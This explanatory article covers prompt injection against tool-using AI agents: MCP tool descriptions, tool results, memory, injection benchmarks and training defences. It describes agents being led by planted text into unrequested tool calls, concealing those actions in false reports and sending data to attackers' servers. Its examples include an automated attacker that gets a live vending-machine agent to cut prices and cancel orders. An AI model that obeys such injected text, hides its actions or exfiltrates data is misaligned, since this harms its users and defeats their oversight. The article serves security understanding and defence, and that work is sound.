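# How injected tool instructions lead AI agents to unauthorised actions, false reports and covert contact with attackers' servers

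## How an AI agent reads and uses its tools

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are programs that do things like search the web or send email. A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to look things up or change anything in the world. Tools also expose the model to text from strangers. Each tool comes with a description written by its provider, and its results may include a web page or an email written by anyone. The model reads all of this in the same stream as its user's requests, and someone who plants instructions in that stream can sometimes get the agent to act on them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can lead an agent to make tool calls its user didn't ask for, give its user a false account of what it did, or exchange messages with an attacker's server.

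### One run of the loop

Suppose a user has connected a budgeting assistant to their bank and asks what they spent in March. The bank offers a tool that lists transactions between two dates. This invented example follows the steps in *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Before the user types anything, the application fetches the tool's description: its name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the inputs it accepts, here a start date and an end date. The application adds this text to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output, and later adds the user's question after it. The model then outputs a call, a structured block containing the tool's name and the dates 1 March and 31 March.

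At this point nothing has happened at the bank. According to Anthropic's guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application's client, which manages connections to tools, sends the request to the bank and gets back a list of transactions. The application adds the list to the context and sends the description, question, call and result back to the model, which answers that the user spent £1,840. If the model had needed more data, such as the transactions from a second account, it would have written another call and the loop would have repeated.

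| Step | Who wrote the new text | Who can see it | Whose credentials are in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description loads | The bank's developers | The model, in full; the user, perhaps only the tool's title | The user's, if the bank wants a login before it lists tools |
| The user asks | The user | The application and the model, but not the bank | The application's account with the model's provider |
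| The model writes a call | The model | The application; the user, if the application asks for approval | The application's account with the model's provider |
| The client executes the call | The model (the client passes on its dates) | The bank | The user's access to the bank |
| The result returns | The bank's software, and whoever wrote the payment references | The application and the model; the user, if the application displays it | The user's access to the bank |
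| The model answers | The model | The user | The application's account with the model's provider |

The model itself has no credentials. Every call to the bank uses the user's access, and a call that serves the user's question looks the same to the bank as one that doesn't.

Several parties contribute to the result. The bank's software supplies the amounts, but merchants choose their own names and people who send money type their own references. So even when neither the bank nor its tool is malicious, the result still includes text written by people the user has never met.

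The model also can't check a description against the tool's code. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRUSTDESC* that the code stays on the application's side, where the model can't see it, and that the model selects tools entirely by their descriptions. If the bank's description misstated what the tool does, the model couldn't tell from its context before the first call, and perhaps not afterwards either.

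Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own machines rather than on the application's side. It repeats the loop there, so a single request from the application may set off several searches before any response comes back. The developer's software receives information about what ran only afterwards.

### A single sequence of tokens

A model receives the description, the question and the result as one long sequence of tokens, not in separate boxes as the table might suggest. Tokens are numbers that each represent a word or a piece of one. The application marks the parts of the sequence with role labels, which are also tokens.

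OpenAI (2025) published the message format that its gpt-oss models use. Every message opens with a special token (number 200006 in the models' vocabulary), followed by the name of a role, a special token that marks the start of the content, the content itself, and a token that closes the message. The roles are system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. In the March example, the list of transactions would arrive as a message whose header names the bank's tool, and its rows would consist of the same kind of tokens as the user's question. When instructions conflict, the models are supposed to give the most priority to the system message and the least to tool output, a ranking known as an instruction hierarchy.

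A role label shows where the application put a piece of text, not necessarily who wrote it. In OpenAI's format, tool descriptions go into the developer message, each as a comment line above the tool's definition. That message also contains the application's own instructions, and it ranks above the user's messages. If the budgeting assistant ran on a model that uses this format, a description written by the bank's developers would sit under a label that outranks the user's question, even though those developers don't work for the company that built the assistant. Ye and colleagues similarly report that tool-using applications in general load tool descriptions into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context.

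Providers also format tool results differently. OpenAI gives them their own message role. Anthropic's interface puts them in a message with the user role, inside a block whose type identifies it as a tool result.

The gpt-oss format also sorts the model's output into channels. Text for the user goes into a channel named "final". The model's reasoning goes into a second channel, which OpenAI advises developers not to show to users, and most tool calls go into a third. This separation is reasonable, since few people want to read raw tool calls, but a user who sees only the final channel depends on the model's own summary of the run.

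### The Model Context Protocol

Developers can connect a model to each tool by hand, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the project's July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

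In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server is a program that offers tools. It can run on the user's own machine or on the internet. The AI application is the host, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. An introductory guide from the MCP project gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor, which creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an outside service, and another when it connects to a server for local files.

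The client requests a list of tools, and the server returns a name, a description and a set of permitted inputs for each. When the model outputs a call, the client sends the tool's name and the chosen inputs to the right server, which returns a result. Since July 2026, each request has been self-contained, with no session linking one call to the next. A server that needs to keep track of something, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier in its result, which the model copies into later calls. Carrying a server's text from one call to the next is therefore a normal part of the model's work.

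Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principles that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and that the full history stays with the host. This only limits what servers can read. The host gathers the tools from every server into one registry for the model, and results from all of them enter the same context. A model that reads the user's bank transactions has therefore also read whatever a weather server's developers wrote about their tool, even though the weather server can't see those transactions.

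The application is responsible for most of the safety checks. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show users the inputs before sending them, but an application can skip both and still comply. A server may also attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. The specification requires clients to treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, as a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains.

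A server may change its list of tools after the user has connected it. The protocol has a notification for this, but the NSA warns that a connected server can often change what it does or what data it can access without new approval, and that users often never learn of the change.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was told to translate a text but instead followed an order contained in it. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He named it after SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input straight into a database command. Developers were building GPT-3 prompts in the same way, by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

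A good remedy for this in databases is to pass the data separately from the command. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

The company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, shortly before the flaw had a name, and later described the report in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

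In these early cases, the attacker was the person typing into the application, which is called direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the application retrieves or loads, and the user is typically the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they built themselves. Bing Chat could read the page open in a user's browser, and they found that instructions on the page affected the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them.

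Indirect injection can also reach more victims than direct injection, which requires an attacker to target each application in turn. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned page can compromise every user whose application retrieves it.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for agents because an attacker may not need a jailbreak if the injected instruction requests something the model would normally do. An email assistant normally sends emails, so the problem with an injected request to send one is that the user didn't ask for it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this.

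### Where outside text enters

Tool descriptions enter the agent's context before the user's question and stay there at every step, even if the agent never calls the tools. The model also reads the descriptions of each tool's inputs. Researchers call it tool poisoning when an attacker plants instructions in any of these descriptions.

Tool results probably give attackers the most opportunities to inject instructions, because so many people can write text that ends up in them. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) result can contain text, images, audio and links to further material. Even a failed call can deliver outside text, because the MCP specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct its inputs and try again. Tool results can cause trouble even when the server isn't malicious. For example, an email tool that works exactly as described will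 return whatever people have sent.

Some agents also store notes between sessions. If an agent saves a note while acting on injected text, a later session may load that note long after the original page or email has gone. When injected instructions survive this way, it is called persistence. Greshake and colleagues raised the possibility in 2023, when ChatGPT add-ons could already save conversations to memory, along with any documents retrieved during them. Memory makes it harder to sort text by its source, because the agent itself wrote the note that carries the injected instructions.

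The least familiar way for text to reach the model is an MCP feature called sampling, which lets a server request output from the user's model partway through a tool call. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), the server writes the messages the model reads and labels them as coming from the user or the assistant. It can also propose a system prompt, though the client may change or ignore it. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that this reverses the usual pattern, where the client decides when to run the model. With sampling, the server controls both the prompt and what happens to the answer.

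MCP's maintainers deprecated sampling in the July 2026 release. The project's proposal to drop it cites its complexity and how few clients had adopted it. Existing implementations will keep working for at least twelve months after the release, so sampling remains on the list for now.

### Three failures

An agent that acts on injected text can take unauthorised actions, give false reports or covertly contact an attacker's server. Greshake and colleagues had described some form of each failure by 2023, when few applications gave a model many tools.

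An unauthorised action is a tool call outside the user's request. For example, a user who asks about their spending in March hasn't asked for a transfer or a search of their email. The request does include calls the user didn't name but that help answer the question, such as first looking up which accounts exist. It is harder to tell what a vaguer request includes, and "sort out my finances" would cover much more than a question about one month.

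A false report is a final answer that omits or misstates what happened. Every summary leaves out some details, and users don't need to know, for example, that the assistant called the transaction tool twice. The omission matters when the agent has carried out an injected action and the answer gives no sign of it, which this report calls "concealment". A false report can also occur without any unauthorised call, such as when an injected instruction causes the assistant to leave one merchant out of the March total.

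Covert contact is communication with an attacker's server that the agent doesn't disclose to its user. It may be a single message that sends private data to someone with no right to it (exfiltration), or a continuing channel through which the attacker sends new instructions (command and control). Agents contact servers all the time, so traffic alone is weak evidence of an attack. The user may even have connected the attacker's server on purpose, believing it to be a weather service, and so expect the contact but be mistaken about what it carries.

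Views differ on why agents follow injected instructions. One view is that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Another is that the fault lies in training, which could teach a model to rank instructions by their source. A third is that the cause lies outside the model, in the permissions that applications give their agents and the trust they place in tools.

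## The view that language models have no boundary between instructions and data

People who blame the model's design argue that nothing inside a language model separates the instructions it should follow from the text it should only work on. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, made this argument to security professionals in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, describes a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. If the candidate has hidden a request for an interview in the CV, the model may act on it. David C argues that developers build such systems as if a robust boundary separated their instructions from the CV, although current models enforce none.

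In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues described the inability to reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data as a "fundamental architectural property" of large language models. Willison has argued similarly since 2022, when he wrote in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI* that a defence that works 99% of the time is no good, because attackers will keep looking until they find the other 1%. He takes this standard from databases, where a complete fix exists.

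### How a database keeps commands and data apart

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by author. The site pastes whatever the visitor types between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the language of databases:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'`

This works for Woolf, but a visitor who searches for O'Brien gets an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. The visitor has accidentally changed the command with a character meant as data, and someone who understood why this happened could change it on purpose.

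In a parameterised query, the developer leaves a placeholder where the name will go:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database receives this template first and works out that it must fetch titles from one table where the author column equals a value to be supplied later. The visitor's text then arrives separately, and the database can only compare it with the author column. It treats the apostrophe in O'Brien, and anything else a visitor might type, as ordinary characters.

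Developers still forget to use parameterised queries. David C says that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, while Atomic Object's *Your AI "Guardrails" Are Just Suggestions* says it is still quite common. Either way, a developer who finds the mistake can fix it permanently. Willison (2025) makes this point in reply to people who say that no security fix is perfect. He says that parameterised queries protect him completely, and that if he makes a mistake, he can fix it and be completely protected again.

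### Why next-token prediction has no equivalent step

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), adds one token to the sequence and repeats. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Even if an application puts its instruction at the start of the prompt, the model doesn't turn it into a fixed procedure and then run that on the data. In the budgeting example, the user's question and the payment references are both among x₁ to xₙ.

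The same is true one level down. Most language models are transformers, in which a mechanism known as attention combines information from earlier tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, write the combination at the point where the model produces its output as a sum of two parts. In simplified notation:

h = Σ(trusted tokens) αⱼWvⱼ + Σ(untrusted tokens) αⱼWvⱼ

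Here vⱼ is the model's internal representation of token j, αⱼ is the weight the model gives that token, and W is a matrix of learned numbers that is the same in both parts. Setting every αⱼ in the second part to zero would stop untrusted text from influencing the output, but it would also make the model useless for tasks that depend on that text, such as adding up transactions for a budget.

Role labels don't create a boundary between instructions and data, since the model has only learned what the labels usually mean. David C argues that detecting injections, highlighting data and training models to prioritise instructions have the same problem, because they all add a distinction to a technology that doesn't inherently make one. Willison (2022), in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, quotes a programmer known as Glyph, who pointed out that the older fixes work by correcting syntax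 errors. A prompt in ordinary language has no formal syntax, so a developer has no such error to correct.

Brodt and colleagues have a different objection to the SQL comparison, which is that it understates the damage. They list the same root cause for SQL injection and prompt injection, a lack of separation between commands and data. But an SQL injection typically affects one database, while a prompt injection can affect whatever the application has permission to use.

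### An "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead of thinking of prompt injection as code injection. The phrase adapts the older term "confused deputy", which means a program with legitimate powers that a less privileged party tricks into using them.

For example, an office print service might be able to write to any file on a shared computer. If a clerk who has no access to the payroll file asks the service to save a print log under that file's name, the service uses its own access to overwrite the payroll. The service can prevent this by checking the clerk's permissions before it writes. The check works because the clerk's login is attached to the request and the file name has its own field, so nothing the clerk types in that field can change whose request it is.

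An agent also acts with someone else's access, but it has no such field to check. The model has to infer from the text whether anyone has made a request and who made it, and the attacker is writing some of that text. A rule such as "only obey the user" therefore depends on the judgement that the attack targets. David C concludes that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of these attacks but can't remove the flaw, and that language models may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection, which is a more cautious forecast than the word "inherently" suggests.

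### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the idea into something measurable. They treat a language model as a function g with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, which returns a probability distribution over possible outputs. They then take a task s, some data d, and a short unrelated request x, which they call a probe. The separation score compares what the model does when the probe is in the data with what it does when the probe is in the instructions:

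sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how much two distributions differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs into one string would behave identically in both cases and score zero, while a model that never followed requests in its data would behave very differently and score high.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe asks for the collective noun for crows. If the output contains "murder", the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model doesn't answer when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when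 they are in the instructions.

On 9,160 such examples, nine models scored between 13% (Phi-3-mini) and 73% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 21%, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 57%, and within each family the less capable model separated instructions from data better. Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models are better at completing the task and answering the probe at the same time.

These low scores are partly an artefact of the test. None of the models had a separate input for data, so the researchers put the data in the user's message, and developers train models to answer users. When the researchers told GPT-4 explicitly which part was data, its score rose from 21% to 95%, although it still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. GPT-4 had also helped to write the dataset, which may have raised its score. Fine-tuning, a further round of training, raised the average score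 of the seven open models from 38% to about 96%, but the share of legitimate probes they answered fell from 68% to 50%. Llama 2 reached a separation score of 93% but answered only 17% of legitimate probes, so it was safe mainly because it followed few instructions of any kind.

### Building separation into the model

Zverev and colleagues suspected that the real solution would involve changing the architecture, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tried this. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same wherever the token appears. ASIDE gives tokens in data a different embedding by splitting the list into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The application decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't undo the rotation by typing a fake label.

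The researchers then trained the models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. The models' separation scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than those of the same models using delimiters and a warning prompt, and the models remained about as useful. On one benchmark of indirect injection, the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another it fell from 45.6% to 28.1%, with large improvements for some models and almost none for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers restored the injected tokens' unrotated embeddings, the model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation itself was protecting the model.

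Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that a mark showing each token's privilege level fades as the text passes through the model's layers if it is added only at the input. Their method adds a learned signal for the privilege level at every layer, which increases the size of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.005%. They also trained the model on examples of attacks. Attacks that an algorithm had optimised using the model's internals succeeded 1.6 to 9.2 times less often than with earlier methods that mark only the input.

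Neither method is equivalent to a parameterised query. The marks are hard to forge, but the model must still learn how to treat marked text, which enters the same attention sum as everything else. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE as the kind of enforced separation needed against prompt injection, which seems too generous given how many attacks still succeeded.

ASIDE's tests involved a single exchange in which instructions and data were easy to tell apart. The distinction is harder to draw for agents, because a tool description is partly both. An outside provider writes it to influence the model's calls. Marking it as data might make the agent worse at using the tool, but marking it as instruction would give the provider the authority that tool poisoning exploits.

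### What follows from having no guarantee

Pant and colleagues offer the most formal version of the argument. Suppose a defence has to tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations, and the two kinds are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

P = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. Individual words certainly overlap: between 62% and 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the model's vocabulary. For representations that take the surrounding text into account, which matter more, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap rather than derive it. They add that an attacker can express the same content in endlessly many ways, while training covers only finitely many.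 They conclude that nothing working solely inside the shared pipeline can guarantee perfect prevention.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it is about guarantees. If training leaves a model's behaviour on some input unchecked, that behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, and the last step of the proof moves too quickly from unchecked to wrong. When Pant and colleagues tried five well-known attack techniques on two small open models, both models refused every time, although the injected text changed the length and wording of their replies. The paper itself says that defences can differ in how well they work in practice.

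Models differ a great deal in how they handle injected questions. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 tests that distinguish whether a model answers an injected question, treats it as part of the text, or drops it. A model asked to translate a document, for instance, should translate any question in it. The table shows how often some of the models made each mistake.

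| Model | Answered the injected question | Dropped it from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% |

SecAlign is a training method that teaches a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. It cut Llama's failures from about half of the tests to fewer than one in a hundred without building an enforced boundary into the model. Both versions lack the boundary, so its absence can't explain that difference. Its absence may help explain the last column, where Llama with SecAlign dropped the question in 29% of tests. Part of the model's security therefore came from discarding text it should have kept. None of the 48 configurations that Hermon and colleagues tested did well on both measures.

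Willison would answer that a low failure rate on a fixed set of tests gives little assurance. Hermon and colleagues chose their probes in advance, whereas a real attacker might adapt them to each model. Even without adapting, an attacker whose attempts each had an independent 1% chance of success would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Willison also observes that every new version of a model could introduce new vulnerabilities, so developers would have to test their defences all over again. These are good reasons to want a guarantee where the stakes are high, though he accepts that a 95% effective defence may be enough for some applications. How often a given agent will fail still has to be measured, because the design of transformers doesn't settle it.

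### People have no such boundary either

Shop assistants hear both customers' orders and con artists' stories, and most don't give the con artists money. People manage without an enforced boundary between instructions and data, so perhaps models could too. OpenAI has repeatedly compared prompt injection to the deception of people. In December 2025, it wrote that prompt injection, "much like scams and social engineering on the web", would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and deals with some customers who try to deceive them. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist such deception better than a person.

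The Decoder objected that the comparison with scams is misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture. This doesn't really answer the point, because if people can resist most fraud without an enforced boundary between instructions and data, lacking one doesn't by itself make someone gullible. The question is what helps people resist fraud and is missing from models.

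In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security in January 2026, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan suggest why people are harder to trick than models. People have instincts about risk, memories of who has treated them well or badly, and workplace procedures for unusual requests. They also tend to stop when something feels off, whereas a model usually carries on. These defences sometimes fail badly, as when a man posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers over long phone calls to strip-search their employees. But a con artist has to deceive each person separately, while one poisoned page can work on many copies of the same model.

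Schneier also co-wrote the paper with Brodt that calls the problem architectural. In their essay, he and Raghavan call prompt injection unsolvable with today's models, but they also say scientists don't know how much of the problem is inherent in how language models work and how much comes from deficiencies in training. They describe models' overconfidence and eagerness to please as training choices, which developers could presumably make differently.

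## The view that models can be trained to rank instructions by source

A second explanation is that models are vulnerable because of how they are trained. Developers train them to follow instructions, but for years did little to teach them whose instructions to follow. If that is the cause, better training could reduce the risk until it is small enough to accept, as banks accept some card fraud.

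The best evidence for this view is that models differ greatly in how well they resist injected instructions, even though none of them has an enforced boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a class of direct attack in which the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but work on the later GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

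The case for training models to rank instructions by source holds even if the training doesn't stop every attack. Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's tasks contains an injected instruction and that the model follows 1% of them. One task in a million then goes wrong. Training that lowers the 1% to 0.1% makes it one in ten million, which many people would accept for a budgeting assistant, though perhaps not for a payroll system. The weak assumption is the rate of one in 10,000, because attackers decide how often to try and will try more often once they find an attack that works.

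### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared a language model to an operating system, which gives its core, the kernel, full access to the machine and gives ordinary programs much less. In the language models of the time, they wrote, "every instruction is executed as if it was in kernel mode", so a stranger's text could have as much power as the developer's.

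"The Instruction Hierarchy" proposes ranking instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and other third parties. The training data needed examples in which the sources agree as well as examples in which they conflict, because a model that saw only conflicts might learn to ignore everything from lower-ranked sources. The researchers built the aligned examples by splitting a request with several parts, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across the levels. The system message might ask for a poem, and the user for Spanish and twenty lines. Since these parts are compatible, the target answer is the poem that the whole request would have produced.

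In the conflicting examples, an instruction from a lower-ranked source contradicts one from a higher-ranked source, and the model is trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For indirect injection, the researchers planted instructions in web search results and trained the model to answer the original question. If the model can't continue without obeying the conflicting instruction, it should decline.

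*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises the training as two stages on GPT-3.5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce target answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it is rewarded for answers that people would rate highly. Both stages train the model to follow compatible instructions from lower-ranked sources and to answer as if conflicting ones weren't there.

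Wallace and colleagues found that the trained model also resisted kinds of attack that they had left out of its training, although it sometimes refused harmless requests. This partly answers the objection that training covers only finitely many phrasings of an attack, because a model doesn't need to have seen every phrasing if it has learned something general about sources.

### A conflict worked through the ranking

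Suppose the budgeting assistant's system message says to give all amounts in pounds. The user asks in English for a one-sentence answer giving their March spending in euros. The tool returns the transactions, and in one payment reference a friend has jokingly asked for the answer in French.

Nothing conflicts with the user's request for one sentence, so the assistant should follow it. The request for euros conflicts with the system message, which ranks higher, so the assistant should give £1,840 and perhaps mention that it can't convert the amount. The payment reference ranks lowest, so the assistant should answer in English. It should still count the friend's payment in the total, because the ranking only stops it from treating the reference as an instruction, not from using it as data.

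An instruction to answer in French doesn't strictly conflict with anything if nobody told the assistant to use English. The same is true of many harmful injections. Users seldom tell the assistant not to send emails, so an injected request to send one contradicts no explicit instruction. A ranking that only settles conflicts wouldn't stop the assistant from following it. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this by treating every instruction in web pages and tool results as conflicting.

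### When a tool result should direct the agent

That rule is easy to train, but an agent that always obeyed it would be close to useless. Suppose a bank's tool returns transactions fifty at a time, and the first result includes an instruction to call the tool again for the next page. An agent that ignored this instruction would add up only the first fifty transactions and give the user a total that was too low, even though no attacker was involved. It would also ignore error messages that explain how to correct its inputs.

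Users sometimes deliberately give outside text some authority. Someone who asks an agent to follow a setup guide wants it to obey instructions written by a stranger. The agent should install the program as described, but it shouldn't upload the user's photographs, even if the guide includes that step.

A ranking by source can't separate legitimate steps from injected ones, because both may arrive in the same tool result under the same label. The model has to judge whether each step serves the user's request. Fetching the next page of transactions clearly does, since it uses the same tool for the same purpose. Calling a second tool to "verify" the account is harder to judge, because some banks might require it.

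Attackers can present an unwanted action as a necessary step. In an example published by OpenAI, a file-search result contained an injected instruction to upload data to an outside server. GPT-5.1 made the tool call, while GPT-5.6 identified the instructions as odd and ignored them. This suggests that training can improve a model's judgement as well as its ranking of instructions, but a single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence of how often it does.

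### Training methods since 2024

The 2026 paper on gravity-weighted optimisation makes the ranking finer, using five levels, which gives ten possible pairs of sources that can conflict. It builds on direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to make the better one more likely. The paper's addition is to make the model learn more strongly from more severe violations. A tool result that overrides the platform's safety rules therefore counts for more than a conflict between two low-ranking sources. *IH-Challenge* (2026) provides a dataset for teaching the hierarchy to frontier models, and *RAISED* (2026) trains agents by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs.

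Models also pick up some of the ranking by accident. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much modern training data consists of conversations with role labels, in which the assistant almost always obeys the system prompt. This makes labelling mistakes more serious, because the more a model has learned to trust its system and developer messages, the more weight it gives to anything an application puts there, including tool descriptions written by strangers.

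The larger change has been the use of automated attackers to generate attacks for training. Human testers are slow, and a fixed set of their attacks soon becomes too easy for the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning to look for weaknesses in the company's browser agent before criminals found them. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach.

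OpenAI trained GPT-Red and a group of defending models at the same time. Each practice scenario specified what the attacker controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a tool's output, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate injections to train GPT-5.6. It does not release GPT-Red.

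Rewarding the defenders for completing the task discourages them from simply ignoring tools, at least when the practice scenarios include cases like the bank's second page. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on tasks designed to reveal unnecessary refusals and found that its normal capabilities were unaffected. This is a better result than SecAlign's, which made Llama safer partly by teaching it to discard text it should have kept.

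GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in OpenAI's internal copy of those from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

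### The laboratories' own figures

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, averaged over all attempts in scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would handle an attacker with a different style. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the failure rate was higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content.

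The same gap appeared in October 2026, when OpenAI published results for GPT-6 Sol, the predecessor of the current GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. At that rate, an attacker who made fifteen independent indirect attempts would have about a 35% chance of succeeding at least once.

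Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the current Fable 5.2, reports results with and without extra safeguards. The main safeguard is a scanner that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic added a second safeguard that blocks dangerous tool calls. The table shows the results.

| Test | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
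|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks collected from public competitions, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not part of the test |
| The same | 15 | 1.0% | Not part of the test |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, newer automated attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
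| Using a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The security company Gray Swan ran the competition benchmark and built the automated attackers for the coding and computer-use tests. In the benchmark, Fable 5.1 failed mostly in tasks that involved a computer screen. When it worked through tools, its failure rate after fifteen attack attempts was 0.0%. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a failure rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

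The successful attacks behind the 56.87% figure were all against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes some requests that look related to hacking to that model, and did so in the tests. In the newer coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and attacks succeeded in nearly nine in ten of those. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

This result is weaker evidence for the training view than it looks, because a filter decided which requests went to which model, so the two models didn't face the same attacks. Gray Swan also trains its attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on new ones, so Fable 5.1 was probably facing attacks fitted to its predecessors. But the filter can't fully explain the result, because Fable 5 had the same kind of filter and some attacks succeeded against Fable 5 itself.

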